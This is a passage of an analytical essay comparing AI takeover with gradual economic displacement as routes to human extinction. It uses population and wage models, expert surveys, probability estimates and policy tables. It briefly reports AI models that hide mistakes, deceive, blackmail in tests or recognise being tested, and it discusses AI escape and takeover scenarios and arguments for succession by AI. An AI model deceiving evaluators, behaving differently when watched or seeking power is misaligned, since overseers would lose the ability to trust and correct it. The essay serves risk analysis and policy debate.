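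For natural selection to act on people and AI as a unit, combinations of the two would have to vary, reproduce and pass on the way they were organised, according to the institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* Heavy reliance on AI wouldn't be enough. Today, someone who uses an AI assistant all day doesn't pass on a copy of it to their children at birth. Companies come closer to meeting these conditions, since a new branch can inherit its parent's working methods and software, but employees can still leave and work elsewhere.

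Such a merger might not be good for people, even though it would neither exterminate nor replace them. The free-living bacteria that joined the first complex cells became mitochondria, which supply those cells with energy and can no longer live alone. Selection on the combined organism favours whatever helps the whole to spread, including changes that leave one partner less independent. People would remain part of the merger only as long as they contributed something AI couldn't easily supply. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a true evolutionary individual of this kind might not have a single mind.

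### Does evolution explain displacement?

In the example of the growing firms, natural selection explains very little. If one group grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first will gain share by simple arithmetic. We would still need to explain why AI-run firms grow faster, and the answer would lie in wages, speed, management and law. "Natural selection" describes the result accurately but doesn't add a new cause. If most owners switched to AI deliberately, their decisions would explain even more of the change.

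Selection explains more when a trait spreads even though the people choosing between systems didn't want it or didn't know about it. Suppose a design that hides its mistakes has successors that become common. To understand why, we need to know both how evaluators chose and what they failed to see. In such cases, AI could become less controllable while everyone was trying to make it safer.

If AI is like a domesticated animal, traits that developers are trying to remove, such as threats and deception, should become rarer with each generation. If Hendrycks is right, these traits should persist or become harder to detect, particularly where competition is strongest. Blackmail has disappeared from Anthropic's test, which fits the first prediction but would also fit the second if the newer models had merely recognised the test.

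For now, people do nearly all the selecting, so evolution mostly describes displacement rather than explaining it, and it explains only some of the traits that AI might pick up. It would explain much more if AI systems copied themselves outside human control, or designed successors faster than people could inspect them. But displacement can happen without either, because a machine with no drive to survive or reproduce can still take someone's job, and its owner can still buy the land that person lives on. *Instrumental succession* (2026) discusses a gradual transfer of agency to AI but warns against assuming that advanced AI will behave like a living organism.

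## Would people who had lost control also die out?

Having no influence doesn't by itself kill anyone. Young children and pets have almost no say in how the world works, and most of them live comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki treat people's effective influence as a quantity between 0 and 1, and a population with an influence of 0 could survive for as long as something kept feeding it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment *relative* if people stay prosperous and *absolute* if they can no longer meet their basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen because AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because people become such a small market that firms stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think this "could plausibly lead to human extinction", but they write far more about how people would lose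 influence than about how they would die.

### When machines take the resources

When two species depend on the same limited resource and one is better at getting it, the other eventually disappears from the area, even if its competitor never attacks it. Biologists call this *competitive exclusion*.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quotes Hans Moravec applying this idea to robots. Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined North and South America, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would likewise compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. The biological example is weaker than he made it sound, since South America still has dozens of opossum species.

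A simple equation shows what exclusion would take. Let N be the number of people and K the number that the available resources could support. Let M be the amount of machine industry, and a the resources that one unit of it takes from people, measured by how many people those resources would have supported. If r is the rate at which the population grows when resources are plentiful, then

dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + aM)/K)

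The human population, N, shrinks whenever N + aM is greater than K. If aM is less than K, the population settles at K − aM. People die out only if aM stays at or above K.

Suppose K is 10 billion, r is 2% a year and there are 8 billion people. Each unit of industry is a data centre with its own solar farm, and the two together take up resources that would have supported 2,000 people.

- *People survive.* With 3 million units, aM is 6 billion. The population falls to 5 billion in about 115 years and levels off at 4 billion.
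- *People die out.* With 6 million units, aM is 12 billion. The population falls to 1 billion in about 220 years and to 1,000 in about 3,600 years.

With 25 million units, the population would fall to 1,000 in about 200 years. These times are only as reliable as the equation, which describes a population adjusting gradually. If farms closed suddenly, people would starve within months.

The first case, in which humanity loses half its people, is also a catastrophe. But the difference between the two cases matters, because an industry that takes most of what people need still leaves some of them alive. To cause extinction, it would have to take nearly everything and keep taking it. If the boom collapsed after a few decades, the survivors could recover. Jedlička criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, and extinction by exclusion depends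 on that assumption more than loss of influence does.

The other quantities can change too. People could raise K by growing food indoors. Machines could lower a by using deserts or moving into space, since they compete with people only for things that both need. The equation also leaves out property and law, which now determine who gets land.

### Wages below the cost of living

In a market economy, people would feel this competition through prices. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article by Matthew Barnett, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard model in which output depends on technology T, labour L, capital C (such as factories and roads) and land W. With invented exponents, it might be

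Output = T × L^0.6 × C^0.3 × W^0.1

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is 0.6 × Output / L. Suppose AI systems increase the supply of labour a hundredfold. If the amount of capital stays the same, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37%, and a 60% increase in productivity from better technology would make up the loss. Barnett therefore thinks wages could stay high for many years after AGI arrives. He expects wages to fall eventually because technology can't improve forever, while land remains scarce.

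Land causes trouble sooner if we compare its price with wages. In this model the rent on a unit of land is 0.1 × Output / W, so

Wage / Rent = 6 × W / L

Technology and capital affect wages and land rents in the same proportion, so they don't change how much land a day's pay can rent. If the supply of labour grows a hundredfold, a day's pay rents a hundredth as much land as before. People who lived on their wages would then need farms that could produce the same food from far less land.

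Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation put a floor under wages, because when workers died, labor became scarcer and the survivors could earn more. Barnett points out that AI would remove this floor, since the lowest possible wage would be the cost of running a machine that does the same job. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes that as computing power expands, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to do a person's work, although some less essential work may remain exclusively human. People could therefore still find jobs but be unable to live on the pay.

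Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. The scenarios in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* go up to 2030 and are less drastic. In the most extreme one, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and other wages grow faster than they otherwise would.

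#### What happened to horses

Working horses are the usual example of labourers whose work was no longer needed. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over their work. Their numbers fell mostly because owners had no reason to breed replacements, although nobody had set out to exterminate them.

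The analogy with horses fits wages but little else. Horses owned no land or shares in tractor companies, they couldn't vote for a pension, and their owners decided whether they had foals. People would own nearly everything at the start of any displacement, including the machines.

Horses didn't die out, because some people liked them, and their numbers later recovered somewhat. If the comparison with horses predicts anything about us, it is that our population would become much smaller and would depend on the affection of whoever was in control.

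### Who would pay for people to live?

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would probably make wages collapse, but they expect most people to become much better off because people can also receive income from other sources, such as investments. They published this on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, so they have an interest in people believing it. Their reasoning is still sound as far as it goes, because a person with no wage could be rich if they owned a small part of a vastly larger economy.

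Ownership also limits the harm from high prices. A family that lives off its own farm doesn't starve because a data centre offers a fortune for the land, since it can refuse or take the money. The people in danger are the billions who own nothing, and they would need transfers funded by taxes.

In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told Blair that governments could tax companies to pay for pensions, then gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

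Renting the land people need might cost quite little. In the model above, landowners receive a tenth of all output as rent. If people needed a third of the land, renting it for them would take about 3.3% of output, less than many rich countries now spend on state pensions. But that share would stay the same as the economy grew, because rents would rise too. The far smaller figures in the argument that AI would spare people out of slight kindness depend on machines also using resources from space.

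All this protects people only while somebody enforces it. Barnett himself says we shouldn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to defend their property. The protection would also have to hold every year. If it had a 0.5% chance each year of failing for good, it would have a 61% chance of lasting one century and an 8% chance of lasting five.

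*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how people who had lost control might die out. In this scenario, robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other effects of the machine economy, although nobody intended to kill humanity.

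This is the clearest account of how displacement could kill people on a huge scale. But it requires every country to lose control of its robots, whether by giving them political rights or in some other way, and to fail to keep enough farmland for its own people. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean killing all or almost all humans, and in their story most of the remaining people die. The last few million might be much harder to starve than the first few billion, particularly if they grow their own food on land that machines don't want.

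### Could people simply stop having children?

Critch and Tsimerman left out falling birth rates because people have less time to avert a more abrupt catastrophe. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) treats this slower danger as a tragedy of the commons, in which people have fewer children for good reasons of their own and the species eventually dies out. It also notes that the United Nations and other agencies don't forecast population beyond 2100.

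A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at 1.4 children per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. The table is based on a starting population of 8 billion and an assumed generation length of 30 years.

| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Population after 300 years | Time until 1,000 people are left |
|---|---|---|---|
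| 1.4 | two-thirds | 139 million | about 1,200 years |
| 1.05 | half | 7.8 million | about 700 years |
| 0.7 | a third | 135,000 | about 430 years |

South Korea's fertility rate has recently been close to the lowest of these, while the world average is still slightly above two children per woman. People would die out only if every group on Earth kept its fertility rate low for centuries.

Extinction is unlikely as long as people are free to choose how many children to have, because groups that want large families would become more common. Suppose that 0.1% of people belong to communities that have three children per woman and persuade their children to do the same, while everyone else has 1.4. After 300 years, those communities would grow from 8 million people to about 280 million and outnumber everyone else by two to one. *The Great Filter hypothesis* is therefore wrong to call extinction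 the inevitable result of falling fertility.

AI could raise or lower birth rates. Artificial companions might replace partners, and a state that didn't need workers would have little reason to encourage births. But free childcare and a guaranteed income might lead people to have more children. There is no good estimate of which effect would be larger. Low birth rates become a serious extinction risk mainly if something suppresses births in every community, and a population without power couldn't prevent that.

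Someone in control might also cause only some people to die out. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which an elite that no longer needs workers uses propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity dies out. Joy called Kaczynski's bombings murderous but saw some merit in the passage. The elite survives, so even this wouldn't be human extinction.

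### Merging with machines, or giving way to them

People might also disappear by turning into something else. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected many of our descendants to become "ex humans" by uploading their minds into computers. He saw intelligent machines as children of our minds, who would learn our skills and share our values. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes two other enthusiasts, Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who thought a more competitive organism would crowd us out of our niche on Earth. They called this "not the end of humanity, only its physical existence as a biological life form".

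Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that an upload would be a different person. If a computer can run one copy of your mind, it can run two. They can't both be you, Torres says, because you would then be in two places at once, and if one of them died you would be both alive and dead. This is a strong objection to scanning a brain and destroying it, but a weaker one to replacing a brain a little at a time, which needn't produce a second copy. People might never agree on when the last human had gone if brains were replaced gradually.

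#### The case for succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, defends succession more directly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
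4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people, and he encourages people to be proud of this. He thinks the universe is moving from an age of things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to an age of design, and that we can choose whether to regard the designed minds as our offspring. He thinks people should avoid feeling entitled to run things because they were here first.

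Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but was not reassured. He pointed out that we would be alarmed at handing power to future Nazis even though they would be human. He also argued that people can be open to change and still worry about what follows, just as a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks would do. Patel would at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary.

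The argument also doesn't show that humanity would die out. Its last step is about who gains power, and people could lose all their power and go on living. If succession were voluntary, some people would refuse. Even if 99% of humanity chose to upload their minds, about 80 million people would remain. Voluntary succession would lead to extinction only if everyone chose it, or if the successors stopped respecting those who refused.

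Other supporters care less about consent. Torres reports that the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco for people interested in a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life. Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist. Their supporters could perhaps reply that they want better minds to exist and don't wish anyone dead, but that intention wouldn't protect people who stood in the way.

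Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position between the two. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. If there is no other sentient life in the universe, our disappearance might end everything valuable in it. They would build artificial successors only to save part of that value if a disaster such as an incurable virus were going to kill us anyway. This is a good reason to prepare successors, but it doesn't justify letting them replace us before such a disaster.

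Whether these routes count as extinction depends on who is left and on whether we mean human extinction or only terminal extinction, the end of *Homo sapiens*.

| Route | Human extinction? | Terminal extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take the land and everyone starves | Yes | Yes |
| Birth rates stay low until nobody is left | Yes | Yes |
| People gradually change into a new, partly artificial species | No, because they have descendants | Yes, once no unmodified people remain |
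| Everyone uploads | Yes, unless uploads are the same people or count as their descendants | Yes |
| AI takes over from people, who live on | No | No |
| AI takes over from people, who all die | Yes, even if we regard the AI as our heir | Yes |

### How would displacement end?

Critch has given what appears to be the only numerical estimate of extinction by displacement. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he gives a 35% chance that people lose control of an early AGI and die as a result. He gives another 50% to a slower process he calls "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually cede the economy to machines and then die from pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. These figures imply a 77% chance (50/65) of extinction by the slower process if people don't die from the early loss of control. He expects the process to become irreversible most probably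 in the 2030s and the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050.

His main reason is that he expects between 1% and 10% of humanity to accept the change and gain power by doing so, until machines replace them too. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction to achieve other goals. That estimate is his impression rather than a survey result.

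Readers raised two good objections. One reader doubted that the slow process would finish, because technology capable of it would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly. Another pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, and that they would have years of advice from AGI on how to avoid it.

Critch's dates also leave very little time for people to die out. Machines would have to run an entire economy without people by the 2030s or 2040s, take nearly all the resources people live on, and reach every surviving community by 2050. Neither low birth rates nor ordinary competition for land could cause extinction that quickly. It would take mass starvation, poisoning or war. A 77% chance of extinction therefore seems much too high, although it remains possible.

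If AI displaced people without a takeover, they would most likely live in comfort but without power for the first several decades. People would begin with nearly all the property, and feeding those who had none would take a small share of a growing economy. They might live as Kulveit and colleagues describe, like cattle "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The Futurist (1999) reported that Moravec expected a long, idyllic retirement from as early as 2050, with people perhaps reduced to the status of animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

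Such a retirement might not last. Over several centuries, low birth rates or a gradual loss of land could reduce humanity to a small protected population. That population would have fewer places to hide and less to bargain with, so one change of policy might wipe it out. In a 1995 prediction recorded by Elon University, Moravec himself imagined a robot civilisation expanding through space towards Earth and transforming matter as it went, and said he didn't think humanity would last long under those conditions.

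Extinction within a century looks less likely than comfortable powerlessness or the survival of a small protected population, because it would happen only if machines took almost everything and nobody with power kept even a few people alive. Extinction within a thousand years is much harder to dismiss. Nobody seems to have published probabilities for the other two outcomes, or an estimate of how long people could survive without power. History offers little help, since ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that anything that could kill everyone would have to be either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented.

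## What does each account imply for the size of the risk and for policy?

The chance that humanity dies out depends on how likely each account is to come true, and on how likely it would then be to kill everyone. Let T be an AI takeover, D a displacement in which people permanently lose control without a takeover, and E human extinction. Then

P(E) = P(T) × P(E | T) + P(D) × P(E | D)

where P(E | T) is the chance of extinction if there is a takeover, and P(E | D) the chance if there is a displacement.

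As an illustration, suppose a takeover is 10% likely and would have a 25% chance of killing everyone, which is Greenblatt's estimate. Suppose also that displacement is 30% likely and would have a 10% chance. The chance of extinction is then

0.10 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.025 + 0.030 = 5.5%

but the chance that people permanently lose control is 10% + 30% = 40%. In about six out of seven of those cases, some people survive.

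Apart from the 25%, these numbers are invented. They show that someone can consistently think extinction is unlikely and human loss of control is quite likely. A takeover is the deadlier event in this example, but displacement adds slightly more to the chance of extinction because it is three times as likely. The formula leaves out the chance that people use AI as a weapon to kill everyone, which would need its own term.

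### What do experts expect?

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question combines extinction with loss of control and doesn't distinguish takeover from displacement as the cause, so the answers don't provide any of these four numbers.

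Someone who believed the numbers in the illustration could reasonably give at least three estimates of the risk: 5.5% if they counted only extinction, 13% if they also counted takeovers that people survived but didn't think comfortable displacement was as severe as extinction, and 40% if they counted every permanent loss of control.

AI Impacts published its newest survey results in September 2026, but researchers had answered the questions in December 2024. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, and another quarter gave 25% or more.

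Since 2023, the median has doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean has risen only about two percentage points from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump this much even if few of them have changed their minds.

The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers also showed that individuals hold mixed views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

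These figures deserve limited weight. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Small changes in wording can also change the answers greatly. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Since the forecasts for nearly the same event differ by 56 years, the answers about extinction are unlikely to be precise.

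Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts frames its question, and reported the complaint that speculative disasters distract from present harms such as discrimination and threats to labour rights. Portfolio reports that when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can think a disaster 10% likely and worry more about something that is already happening.

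Elsewhere in the AI Impacts survey, 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and around 70% for authoritarian control and growing inequality. The last three are closer to displacement than to takeover. But the answers are limited evidence about the two accounts, because respondents were rating how much concern each scenario deserved, and manipulation or inequality can do great harm without ending human control.

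AI systems give a more uniform answer. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and had each choose the most likely cause. The median estimate was 10%, and 88% of answers named "rogue AI" as the cause. Another 10% named an "AI race", the category that includes evolutionary pressures that lead to humanity being displaced.

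This result doesn't show that takeover is nine times as likely as displacement, because the AI race category also covers automated warfare and the models could choose only one cause. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. If so, the result mostly shows that people have written more about takeover than about displacement.

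#### Estimates of extinction alone

Some researchers at AI companies have given figures for extinction itself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the risk at more than 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% and gives no date.
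- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's. If a takeover has only a 25% chance of killing everyone, and is the only way AI could do so, then a 10% risk of extinction requires a 40% chance of takeover. A 50% risk would require an impossible 200% chance. Irving must therefore think that takeovers are much deadlier or that AI could also kill everyone in some other way, or be using "extinction" to cover more than everyone's death.

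These researchers are also not a representative sample. Irving was one of twelve current and former AI company employees whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed on video. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

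Christiano's latest warning is about a different outcome, loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but someone could accept his warning in full and still expect most of humanity to survive.

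Forecasts of smaller disasters don't help much in estimating the risk of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. An event could meet that threshold by killing about one in every 160 million people now alive.

In an October 2026 poll of Americans, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. "High risk" isn't a probability, and depending on AI for decisions is less severe than losing control permanently. Still, the answers differed greatly between outcomes, and AI Impacts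 could also ask researchers about each outcome separately.

#### Why do they disagree?

People who disagree about the risk of extinction mostly agree that it would be terrible. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

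The guests also disagreed about jobs mainly because they made different forecasts and causal claims. Their disagreement about AI's effect on human relationships had more to do with values and definitions. On the cultural side of displacement, then, two people could agree on every fact about AI companions and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

### What do the biosphere and human labour change?

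Lovelock's argument and AI's need for workers both affect P(E | T), the chance that a takeover leads to extinction. They give an AI that has just taken over a reason to wait before it does anything that would wreck the climate or kill its workforce. This delay might only postpone people's deaths unless they can use it to regain control. In the illustration, if they had a one in five chance of doing so while the AI still needed them, P(E | T) would fall from 25% to 20%.

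Both arguments also affect who would survive, since neither gives an AI a reason to keep a retired teacher alive.

Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work and survive the consequences. Plantation owners in the Caribbean depended completely on enslaved workers, and used violence to keep them working.

The two arguments are most useful to policymakers as a source of milestones. Governments could track how many people AI production still needs, whether any company can run a mine or a chip factory without staff, and how quickly machines' energy use is doubling. They could also decide in advance how to respond to each milestone. For example, a government might require stronger security at AI companies as the number of essential workers fell, or keep the power supply under human control even after machines could run it more cheaply.

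Governments would have to set the limits on energy use early. If energy use began to double every year and they waited for clear signs of warming, they would have only a few years left to stop the growth.

### Does the death toll matter?

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks his estimate of the death toll from an AI takeover should hardly change anyone's priorities. He writes that on most worldviews, it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Even if everyone survived, people would have lost power, and the long-run future would probably be much worse than it could have been.

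A reader of Hanania's post made a similar point about extinction itself, arguing that people should try to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller whether it is 2% or 17%.

This is a good argument for preventing a takeover in either case, but it doesn't settle how to divide effort between takeover and displacement. In the illustration, displacement contributes 3 percentage points to the chance of extinction. A takeover contributes 1 point if it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 9 points if it has a 90% chance. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would therefore focus on preventing displacement in the first case and takeover in the second.

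The death toll also matters to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today. If 90% of them would die in a takeover instead of 25%, that is 5.2 billion more deaths. Greenblatt's view is more natural for people who care most about the very long-term future, because humans would no longer control that future after any takeover.

Finally, the death toll affects how much danger people should accept to prevent a takeover. A government that believed everyone would otherwise die might risk a war to shut down another country's AI project. That risk would be much harder to justify if most people were likely to survive. And if survival depends on an AI's slight regard for people, research on instilling that regard could save billions of lives even if it never prevented a takeover. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths without stopping AI from taking over in the long run.

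### Which remedies address which account?

People trying to prevent a takeover work mostly on the AI and the company that builds it. *Alignment research* aims to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Testers look for models that deceive people or can break into other computers, and security teams try to stop models from escaping. This work might not help against displacement, which may not require misaligned AI.

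Preventing displacement requires making sure that people keep an income when wages fall, and that governments still have reasons to listen to people whose work they no longer need.

| Measure | Effect on takeover | Effect on displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Makes AI less likely to seek power | May speed it up, because firms hand more work to AI they trust |
| Testing before release | Can reveal dangerous goals or abilities | Little, since a harmless model can still replace workers |
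| Security | Makes it harder for AI to escape or for anyone to steal it | Little |
| Spreading ownership of AI firms | Little | Gives people an income that doesn't depend on wages |
| Keeping soldiers, police and senior officials human | Denies AI direct control of weapons and government | Keeps rulers dependent on people who can refuse orders |
| Slower development of new models | Gives researchers more time | Gives society more time, though firms can still adopt existing models |

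Unlike most measures, keeping armies human would help against both extermination and gradual replacement. It may also be one of the hardest measures to maintain, since a country with an automated army could defeat a country without one.

Slowing down would also help with both risks, but each kind of slowdown helps more with one than the other. A pause in training would prevent more dangerous models from arriving, at least while it lasted, but firms could still replace staff with models they already had. Limiting how quickly firms could automate would protect workers but wouldn't stop developers from building systems that might take over.

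#### When a remedy for one makes the other worse

Companies keep people in many jobs partly because they don't trust AI to do the work unsupervised. If alignment research made AI completely reliable, that reason would disappear, and people could lose their jobs and influence sooner.

In the illustration, displacement happens in a third of the futures without a takeover (30/90). Preventing takeovers therefore leaves slightly more futures in which displacement can happen. The table shows the effect on the totals.

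| | Takeover | Displacement | Permanent loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 10% | 30% | 40% | 5.5% |
| Alignment research halves the chance of takeover | 5% | 31.7% | 36.7% | 4.4% |
| New policies halve the chance of displacement | 10% | 15% | 25% | 4.0% |
| AI gains a slight regard for people, which halves the chance that a takeover kills everyone | 10% | 30% | 40% | 4.3% |
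| Takeover is half as likely, but reliable AI raises displacement to 45% of the remaining futures | 5% | 42.8% | 47.8% | 5.5% |

In the last row, extinction is as likely as before, and permanent loss of control is more likely. This isn't a reason to give up on alignment, because loyal AI could also help people foresee displacement and negotiate rules against it, which might lower the risk of losing control instead of raising it. But someone who worked only on alignment would be relying on others to use loyal AI well.

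Measures against displacement can also make a takeover more likely. Giving everyone their own powerful AI would spread power, but it would also create millions of chances for one to escape or for someone to misuse it. A single government project would be easier to secure, but it would give that government machines that could replace its soldiers and officials.

### The proposals of 2026

The most prominent proposals of 2026 mainly address the risk of takeover. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should slow.

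Irving thought this was too little. SMARTmania reports that he thinks AI companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, because each of them could simply stop. He is right that a company can stop, but how much that would reduce the danger depends on whether less careful companies would take its place.

Coordination would be hard in any case. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one serving customers.

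Researchers disagree about whether AI development should slow down. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it does now, 29% if it kept its current pace and 34% if it developed more slowly. A larger share, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety. In a much smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped.

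Low estimates of risk are a poor argument against such measures. As another comment on Hanania's post points out, some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to restrict AI. If reassuring forecasts led a government to do nothing, its inaction would make those forecasts wrong. Williams avoids this problem by stating what his estimate assumes about policy.

President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", but in September he met several technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company had tested and guarded its models properly, but a company could pass that audit and still sell software that made millions of people unnecessary.

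State laws that require audits would have the same gap, though courts could enforce them, unlike the accord. To address displacement, auditors would also have to examine the customers, such as a ministry that had let AI make its decisions and could no longer overrule them.

The dialogue between the United States and China could address the risk in either account. A misaligned AI would threaten both governments, so they have a common interest in warning each other about dangerous incidents and agreeing on tests. Displacement is harder to negotiate because a country that protected its workers or kept human soldiers might fear that the other would gain an economic or military advantage. An agreement could remove that fear, but each government would have to accept limits on machines that might make it richer and less dependent on its own citizens.
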